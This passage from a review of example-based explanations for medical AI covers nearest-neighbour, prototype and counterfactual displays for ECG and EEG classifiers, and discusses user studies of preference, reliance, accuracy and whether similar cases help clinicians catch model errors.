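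It would help to count how many people the 50 neighbours come from, but the preprocessed files give only each beat's values and class, so a researcher would have to go back to the original recordings to identify the person. Other collections don't identify patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection* uses one of these, treats each recording as a separate patient and checks for near-duplicates among the positive cases. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that some studies don't say whether one patient's ECGs could appear in more than one part of the data.

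### The same trace with two labels

The cardiologists who labelled the MIT-BIH beats could see the surrounding rhythm, but the network receives one beat at a time. Li and colleagues explain that this matters because a supraventricular beat often has much the same QRS shape as the normal beats around it and is recognised by its early arrival.

The preprocessed trace leaves out most of that evidence. Suresh and colleagues describe the T wave as the spike at the beginning of the signal, which implies that the trace starts around the R peak and omits the gap before it. Suppose two beats have the same shape, and each is followed by another beat 0.85 seconds later. The first came 0.8 seconds after the previous beat, and the cardiologists labeled it normal. The second came after only 0.5 seconds, and they labeled it supraventricular. If the median gap in both windows is 0.8 seconds, both traces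 contain the same 120 numbers followed by zeros, so no network could label both beats correctly from the traces alone.

If a beat like this has neighbours with both labels, the labels could depend entirely on a gap that is neither shown to the physician nor given to the network. The physician may still look for a visible difference between the two groups.

Li and colleagues measured how much the missing context matters. They reclassified 867 abnormal beats that had come first or last in their ten-second windows, this time using windows centred on each beat. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 69.4%, with 131 errors corrected and 54 correct classifications made wrong.

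### Highlighting the matching parts

A display can mark which part of the new signal matches which part of the neighbour. Kenny and colleagues do this for photographs in four steps:

1. Divide the output of the network's last convolutional layer into small regions, and score how much each contributes to the predicted label.
2. Select the region of the new image with the highest score.
3. Search the 50 nearest training images for the region with the most similar hidden numbers. Ignore any region that scores less than a fifth of the highest score in its own image.
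4. Draw a box around both regions.

They also developed a version that cuts each image into patches. To test it, they hid the important patches in the training images and trained the network further. Accuracy on photographs of birds fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they hid random patches. On a much broader collection of photographs, the gap was smaller, at 65.7% against 68.4%. This supports the choice of patches, especially for birds, but it doesn't show that the network learned to use a particular part of the new image from the matching part of its neighbour.

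The boxes can still resolve some ambiguities. In one example, a network labels a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the boxes show that it matched the lemons, not the pie. When 163 people judged whether labels were correct, boxes raised their average rating of ambiguous errors in one set of images from 2.83 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. The effect was small, and Kenny and colleagues found it in an analysis they had not planned.

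For a heartbeat, two boxes around the QRS complexes would let a reader rule out the T wave, but not tell whether width, height or slope mattered. In the interface's trial, a medical student looking at a display that highlighted parts of the beat asked, "is it looking at the height of this, is it looking at width?" Other features, such as heart rate and electrical hum, have no single location to highlight.

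Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, avoid this problem by splitting a signal into components that an expert can name. Each component gets a weight between zero and one, and the software lowers the weights as far as it can without changing the model's output by more than a set amount. The components that remain are the ones the output depends on. They applied this to models that use data from wearable devices, including one that detects epileptic seizures. They did not use neighbours, but a hospital could run the same analysis on a new beat and its neighbour. If the network's output depended on the hum in both, that would be good evidence that the hum helped make them similar.

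Deleting a feature is a simpler test. Li and colleagues' system writes explanations that cite the QRS width, the P wave (the small bump before the QRS complex) or the regularity of the rhythm. When they disrupted the cited feature in 160 beats, accuracy fell to 1.9%, compared with 92.5% when they disrupted an unrelated region. This shows that the system depends on those features, but it is weaker evidence about which properties of them the system uses. Damage to the QRS complex would probably cause errors in any heartbeat classifier, whether it relied on width or height.

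### Changing the signal until the label flips

Similar cases with a different label can help show which part of the signal mattered. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, describe Native Guide, which finds the nearest training case from another class and copies part of it into the new signal. It starts with a short stretch, chosen for its influence on the classifier, and lengthens it until the classifier's output changes. If no shorter stretch changes the output, it returns the whole training case.

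For the pair at the start of this section, the method might replace the broad QRS complex with the narrow one from a normal beat. If the network then returned "normal" with the run of zeros unchanged, the length of the trace alone could not produce the ventricular label. But the copied complex may also differ in height and slope, so the result wouldn't prove that width was the reason the label changed.

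Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on a small set of heartbeats, either normal or showing a heart attack. Four automatic checks for unusual signals flagged 2% to 26% of the beats it altered, compared with 22% to 50% of those altered by a method that can change any point freely. On one check, the two methods were almost equal, at 26% and 28%. Native Guide can also give two different answers for the same beat by starting from two different training cases. Each answer shows a change that is enough to flip the label, but other changes may also be enough.

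Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, extend the idea to ten-second ECGs with 12 leads. To help select 27 real ECGs as templates for five diagnostic classes, they use feature attributions, which estimate how much each point contributed to an output. They call the templates prototypes, but the network doesn't use them to decide. For a new patient, the software picks the closest template with the target diagnosis and copies parts of it into the patient's ECG, starting where the two differ most and adding more until the network returns that diagnosis. One version first aligns the R peaks of the two ECGs.

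| Version | Share of the signal changed | Share that reached the target diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole template | 98.4% | 100% |
| Selected stretches | 79.6% | 100% |
| Selected stretches, aligned | 78.0% | 81.3% |

The perfect score for whole templates means little, because the researchers chose only ECGs that the network already classified correctly. The changes are also far too large to isolate a feature, since even the aligned version changes an average of more than 9,000 of the 12,000 values in an ECG of this format. The software ranks stretches by how much the two ECGs differ, giving extra weight to the R peaks, so the network may not rely on a stretch that was changed.

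With alignment, the network classified 98.9% of the altered ECGs as the target condition when the target was a heart attack, but only 13.2% when it was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Mozolewski and colleagues point out that only 23 hypertrophy recordings were suitable as templates. The small number of templates can't fully explain the low rate, because the versions without alignment used the same recordings and always succeeded. Alignment stretches the template between R peaks and sets the signal beyond the first and last matched peaks to zero. This seems to remove or distort something the network uses to recognize hypertrophy.

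### What several neighbours can rule out

A single pair is a hard test of explanation by similar cases, since the interface retrieves 50 beats and draws five. If all five are broad but their heart rates vary, width is a more likely reason for their similarity than rate. If half of all training beats have a feature that the network ignores, the chance that five independently chosen neighbours all have it is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

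Neighbours are rarely that independent. Five beats from one person are likely to share the same width, rate, recorder and electrical hum, so comparing them rules out almost none of the features the model might have used. Neighbours can also share a feature because it is typical of the diagnosis. If 95% of all ventricular beats are broad, five ventricular beats drawn at random will all be broad 77% of the time. One physician in the interface's trial thought the model was right because every similar example had a broad QRS complex, which was sound medical reasoning but weak evidence that the network had used width.

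Physicians can also agree on a feature that belongs to a different beat. One participant, shown a beat whose neighbours were split between normal and supraventricular, suggested that the P wave explained the split because the normal neighbours had one and the others didn't. But in a trace that begins around the R peak, any later P wave belongs to the next beat. The network may still have used it, but a cardiologist wouldn't use it to diagnose the beat shown.

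A better display would show one neighbour per person, next to beats that have the same label but lie farther away in the network's representation. A feature that the neighbours share and the distant beats lack is a much better candidate for the part that mattered than one common to the whole class. Changing that feature alone would then show whether it affects the network's output.

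## Whether similar cases help people judge a prediction

A physician can rely on a blood test without knowing its chemistry, as long as they know when the result is likely to be wrong. People who hold the fourth view want similar cases to show when a network's prediction is likely to be wrong. If 48 of a heartbeat's 50 neighbours have the label that the network returned, and their traces nearly coincide, the physician has a reason to accept the label, but if only 26 have it, the physician has a reason to look again. Cardiologists labelled those neighbours, so the neighbours are evidence about the diagnosis even if the network never compared the new beat with them.

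An explanation could therefore be unfaithful and still useful, and only studies of people can show whether it is. Researchers have measured four things, and a display can improve one of them without improving the others:

- **Preference** is which explanation people like best.
- **Reliance** is how often they go along with the model. It is well placed only if they do so more often when the model is right.
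- **Accuracy** is how often their own final answer is correct.
- **Predicting the model** means working out in advance what it will return for a new patient.

### Accepting and rejecting labels in the ECG interface

Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and three fourth-year medical students through their own contacts. In video calls that lasted 52 minutes on average, the participants looked at one heartbeat at a time and thought aloud about its class and the model's output. They used three screens:

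1. The comparison screen showed the network's label and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that seemed most important. The highlights came from LIME, a common method that alters the input many times and estimates which parts affect the output most.
2. The second screen showed the 50 neighbours and their majority label.
3. The third added the signal editor.

The first two screens came in random order, and the editor always came last. Suresh and colleagues told participants that each screen used a different model and that the models performed well overall. Each screen had 12 beats, three from each class, with eight correct predictions and four wrong ones.

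| | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |
| Difference | −9 points | 22 points | 17 points |

When shown highlights, participants accepted wrong labels more often than correct ones. When shown neighbours, each person accepted about one fewer of the four wrong labels, and agreement with correct labels did not fall. This is the best evidence for the fourth view in work on heartbeats, because the neighbours didn't just make people more trusting or more suspicious overall.

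Differences between participants probably don't account for the 25-point drop for wrong predictions. The standard deviations were 0.23 with highlights and 0.27 with neighbours. If we treat the scores as coming from two separate groups of 14, the drop has a standard error of about 9 points. The 6-point rise for correct predictions has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance.

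But the result for wrong predictions comes from only four beats per screen, so one or two unusual beats could change it a lot. The errors may also have been easier to spot on some screens than on others, since they came from the network's own output on the first screen and from the neighbours' vote on the rest. No screen showed a label alone, so the highlights may have made people worse at spotting errors without the study detecting it. If they did, some of the neighbours' advantage comes from the harm done by the highlights.

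Agreement also differs from accuracy, because participants who didn't accept a wrong label often asked for more information about the signal or the patient instead of naming another class. In a hospital, that caution could prevent a misdiagnosis, but it could also lead to unnecessary tests, since participants also didn't accept 30% of the correct labels.

### What the neighbours and the editor brought to light

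Recordings of the sessions suggest why the highlights did so badly. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the right answer at first, then saw the network's wrong label and found reasons for it. One began to call a beat abnormal, noticed that the network had labelled it normal, and settled on normal because of its small QRS complex and the slope of its T wave. A highlighted region gives a reader little reason to doubt a wrong label, since almost any part of a heartbeat has some feature that fits the label.

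People could check the prediction against the neighbours. All 14 said they put less weight on the prediction when the overlaid traces varied a lot. In one case most of the neighbours were normal, but a physician decided that the supraventricular ones looked more like the new beat and correctly chose supraventricular. The physician based this on a missing P wave, although a P wave in these traces probably belongs to the next beat. This hardly matters for the fourth view, because the comparison still led to the right diagnosis.

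A split among the neighbours could also reassure people. One physician could not decide between supraventricular and ventricular, saw that the neighbours were divided in the same way, and decided to examine the patient further. A probability of 50% indicates much the same uncertainty, but eight participants had trouble judging a prediction's reliability from the highlights screen.

Neighbours with labels that looked wrong confused participants. One student said of beats labelled ventricular, "I think they're normal." The cardiologists who labelled those beats had seen the surrounding rhythm, which the student couldn't see. Participants also struggled when the neighbours looked unlike the new beat. They didn't realise that the training data might contain too few beats of that kind until the researchers explained it after the session. A display could show the number of training beats in each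 class from the start.

The editor lets users make the signal taller, flatter, wider or narrower, either as a whole or in a selected region. The researchers chose these four operations with a cardiologist. After each edit, a new row of neighbours appears, with lines connecting the beats that are in both rows. Six participants not only tested guesses about the model but also made several small edits to see whether the label stayed the same. One saw the label switch quickly from supraventricular to normal and lost confidence in the model's ability to tell those classes apart. Seeing this instability is useful even if nobody can explain it.

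Five participants sometimes couldn't understand an edit's effect, usually when it brought in more normal neighbours instead of more abnormal ones. They then relied less on the model, which was appropriate because the model is less accurate for the rare classes. The medical students often didn't know what to test.

Even so, the editor didn't reduce agreement with wrong labels any further. The comparison is weak because everyone used the editor last, when they had more practice and perhaps less patience. The task was also simpler than reading an ECG in a clinic, where a physician would normally see a strip of beats from several leads on a measuring grid.

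### Higher accuracy with an EEG aid

Barnett and colleagues directly measured how accurately people classified EEGs with and without help from their prototype network, ProtoPMed-EEG. They invited 13 people, and eight completed the study. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields as different as neurology and dermatology, but no EEG experts. After basic training, participants sorted the same 100 EEGs into six classes twice, two weeks apart, once with the aid and once without it, in random order.

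Mean accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight users improved significantly. These users were much like the people who might use such a system when no specialist is available.

The user study doesn't show that the similar case helped. Users with the aid saw one prototype beside the new EEG and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class, while users without it saw neither. If the network classified 80 of the 100 EEGs correctly, for example, someone who always picked the tallest bar would score 80% without looking at the prototype. Users also agreed with one another more often when they had the aid, on 62% of EEGs instead of 47%, as we would expect if they were all looking at the same bar chart.

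Participants took longer with the aid, averaging 32 seconds per EEG compared with 25 without it. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the two signals, but they could equally have spent it reading the bar chart. A third condition, with the bar chart but no prototype, would separate the two effects.

The choice of EEGs also limits the result. Barnett and colleagues picked samples on which the experts largely agreed, so that the correct answer was clear. The network was probably wrong about few of these, so users had little chance to show whether they could reject a bad prediction. This selection also excluded most borderline recordings, for which comparison with earlier patients might help most.

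Seven users answered a survey afterwards. All seven felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the session with the aid, and three felt this after the session without it. None had received feedback on their answers, so they had little basis for judging whether they had improved.

### What people prefer

The largest study measured which explanations people prefer, which is the outcome of the four that matters least to a patient. Jeyakumar and colleagues collected 4,970 comparisons from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed an input, the model's label and two explanations, and the participant chose the explanation they thought was better. For heartbeats, people chose similar training cases in 84.8% of the comparisons that included them.

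| Explanation of a heartbeat's label | Chosen when available |
|---|---|
| Similar training cases | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ (highlighting) | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps (highlighting) | 40.4% |
| SHAP (highlighting) | 32.8% |

People also preferred similar cases for photographs and spoken words. For short texts, they chose them only 43.7% of the time, and the nearest training examples often seemed unrelated to the input. People therefore seem to prefer similar cases when the resemblance is noticeable. Jeyakumar and colleagues were impressed that some of the retrieved sounds and heartbeats matched the input even in their noise. People may find such a match convincing, but for a heartbeat it could just mean that both beats came from the same person or recorder.

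They also point out that people can dislike highlighting because it accurately shows what the network used. On heartbeats, it sometimes marked a flat stretch instead of the spikes. If the network did use the flat stretch, for instance because its length reflects the heart rate, the highlight was correct even though people disliked it.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Jeyakumar and colleagues called it an ill-posed question to ask an average person which explanation of an unfamiliar signal they prefer. Another wanted the judges to be people who could read an ECG, and a third asked what "better" meant. The second objection is hard to answer, because few of the survey's participants could have worked out the true label of an ECG. The researchers therefore gave them the label, whereas in the other parts of the survey participants had to judge for themselves whether the model was right, as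 a check on their attention.

Researchers have also asked medical professionals which explanations they prefer, but the choices were other kinds of explanation. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, a 2025 study of heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, medical professionals preferred highlighted regions to counterfactual displays because the highlights better matched how they read an ECG.

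Song and colleagues asked more specific questions about their prototype network, ProtoSSL. Seven fourth-year medical students from one American school looked at 20 test ECGs, five for each of four diagnoses: a heart attack at the front of the heart, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, and premature ventricular beats. For each ECG, the students saw one prototype from ProtoSSL and one from a network that had learned its prototypes from labels, in random order and without knowing which was which.

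| Question | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4% yes | 66.4% yes |
| Is this a convincing match for the test ECG? | 82.9% yes | 67.9% yes |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, which means that every student rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. The overall preference is therefore fairly secure. The students agreed much less about individual ECGs, and often differed on whether a match was convincing. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

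Yet the frozen version of ProtoSSL that the students saw was the less accurate of the two networks. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels may favour prototypes that help separate the classes but are less typical of a diagnosis. A hospital that chose between these networks by asking staff which examples they liked would have chosen the less accurate one.

The students saw only ECGs that both networks had classified correctly. This was a sensible way to keep the labels from affecting how they judged the examples, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it measures acceptability, not clinical usefulness. A network that finds convincing matches for its correct labels may find equally convincing ones for its mistakes, in which case the better examples would do more harm.

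### Following wrong advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, looked for this kind of harm. They asked people without diabetes to imagine having it and choosing whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A made-up system recommended a dose based on facts such as the temperature, planned exercise or hours of sleep. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw a rule, and a third also saw two past situations: a similar one in which the same advice had been correct, and a different one in which the opposite advice had been correct.

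In the experiment on reliance, 45 people first made 18 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The system was right in 12 of the 18, so they could learn when it failed. They then made 30 more decisions without feedback. People who saw examples followed the system's advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. Rules had a similar but less certain effect, which was only just significant after the researchers excluded one participant. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the decisions.

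Reliance can rise without changing accuracy because the benefits and costs cancel out. Suppose the advice is right in 20 of 30 decisions:

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 16 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20 | 16 + 6 = 22 |
| With examples | 19 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 26 | 19 + 3 = 22 |

These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern van der Waa and colleagues describe. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, and the group with examples did make slightly more correct decisions than the others.

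The result seems to contradict the ECG study, in which neighbours made people less likely to accept a wrong label. The participants may explain part of the difference, since physicians can use their training to compare two heartbeats, while the people choosing insulin doses had little relevant knowledge. The examples also differed. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and the most similar past situation was always one in which the advice had worked, which gave participants little reason to doubt the system. The ECG interface shows whatever neighbours it finds, including beats with other labels.

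This is a good reason not to show only the cases that agree with a prediction, even on a small screen. Showing a single prototype of the predicted class has the same weakness.

Clinical studies of other kinds of support also find that supporting evidence can persuade physicians too well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study also reports two rates that would suit research on similar cases:

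- Among physicians who had been wrong alone and received correct advice, the share who adopted it was 34% when the advice had no supporting citation and 77% when it had one.
- Among physicians who had been right alone and received wrong advice, the share who kept their own answer was 92% without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not have caused the whole change. If they did, they raised the first rate by 43 points and lowered the second by 57. The benefit then outweighs the harm only if the first situation is more than about 1.33 times (57/43) as common as the second. A persuasive display can therefore be helpful or dangerous, depending on how often the model corrects its users and how often it misleads them.

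Like a citation, a similar case gives the reader something real to check, but checking it may confirm only that the case exists and looks similar. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes clinical research more broadly and reports that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations led lay people to defer more to the model, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors. This fits the contrast between the heartbeat and insulin studies, and is a reason to be careful about applying results from lay volunteers to cardiologists, or from cardiologists to patients who read their own data at home.

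### Predicting the model

In their other experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations help people understand a system. Another 45 people saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and named the fact that decided it. Rules helped people name the deciding fact, but examples helped no more than having no explanation. Neither significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

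People's sense of their own understanding had a correlation of about zero with how well they predicted the advice, and a weak correlation (0.19) with how often they named the right fact. This makes it harder to be reassured by the physicians who felt more confident after using the signal editor, or by the EEG users who felt that they had improved.

The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. People who saw no explanation already named the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people need time to work out a boundary from examples, and 18 situations may not have been enough.

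One reviewer of the preference survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues proposed a different test, in which people use an explanation to guess whether the model's label is correct, and a control group guesses without one. That would show whether similar cases help people catch errors, but not whether people can predict the model's output. To test prediction, researchers could show people some beats with their neighbours, then remove the neighbours and ask people to predict the network's output for new beats from other patients.

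The same study could measure reliance and accuracy. Physicians would first classify each beat alone, then see one of four displays and answer again:

| Display | What a comparison with it would show |
|---|---|
| The label | The effect of any further information |
| The label and its probabilities | Whether cases add anything to a bar chart |
| The label, its probabilities and the five nearest training beats | The effect of similar cases |
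| The label, its probabilities and five random training beats with that label | Whether the resemblance to this patient matters |

The last display is a kind of placebo. If random ventricular beats helped physicians as much as the nearest ones did, the benefit would come from being reminded what ventricular beats look like. If the random beats were just as persuasive when the label was wrong, that would be a reason for caution about showing examples at all. The researchers could use the first answers to calculate both rates from the language-model study. This isn't possible for the ECG interface because its users saw the beat and the output together.

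Researchers running such a study would still have to decide how many errors to include. The interface's network is wrong about 1.7% of test beats, so a realistic session of 100 beats would contain about two mistakes, too few to measure how well participants catch them. Suresh and colleagues made a third of the predictions wrong. This gave them more errors to study, but it may also have made their participants more watchful than a physician who has just seen fifty correct labels in a row.
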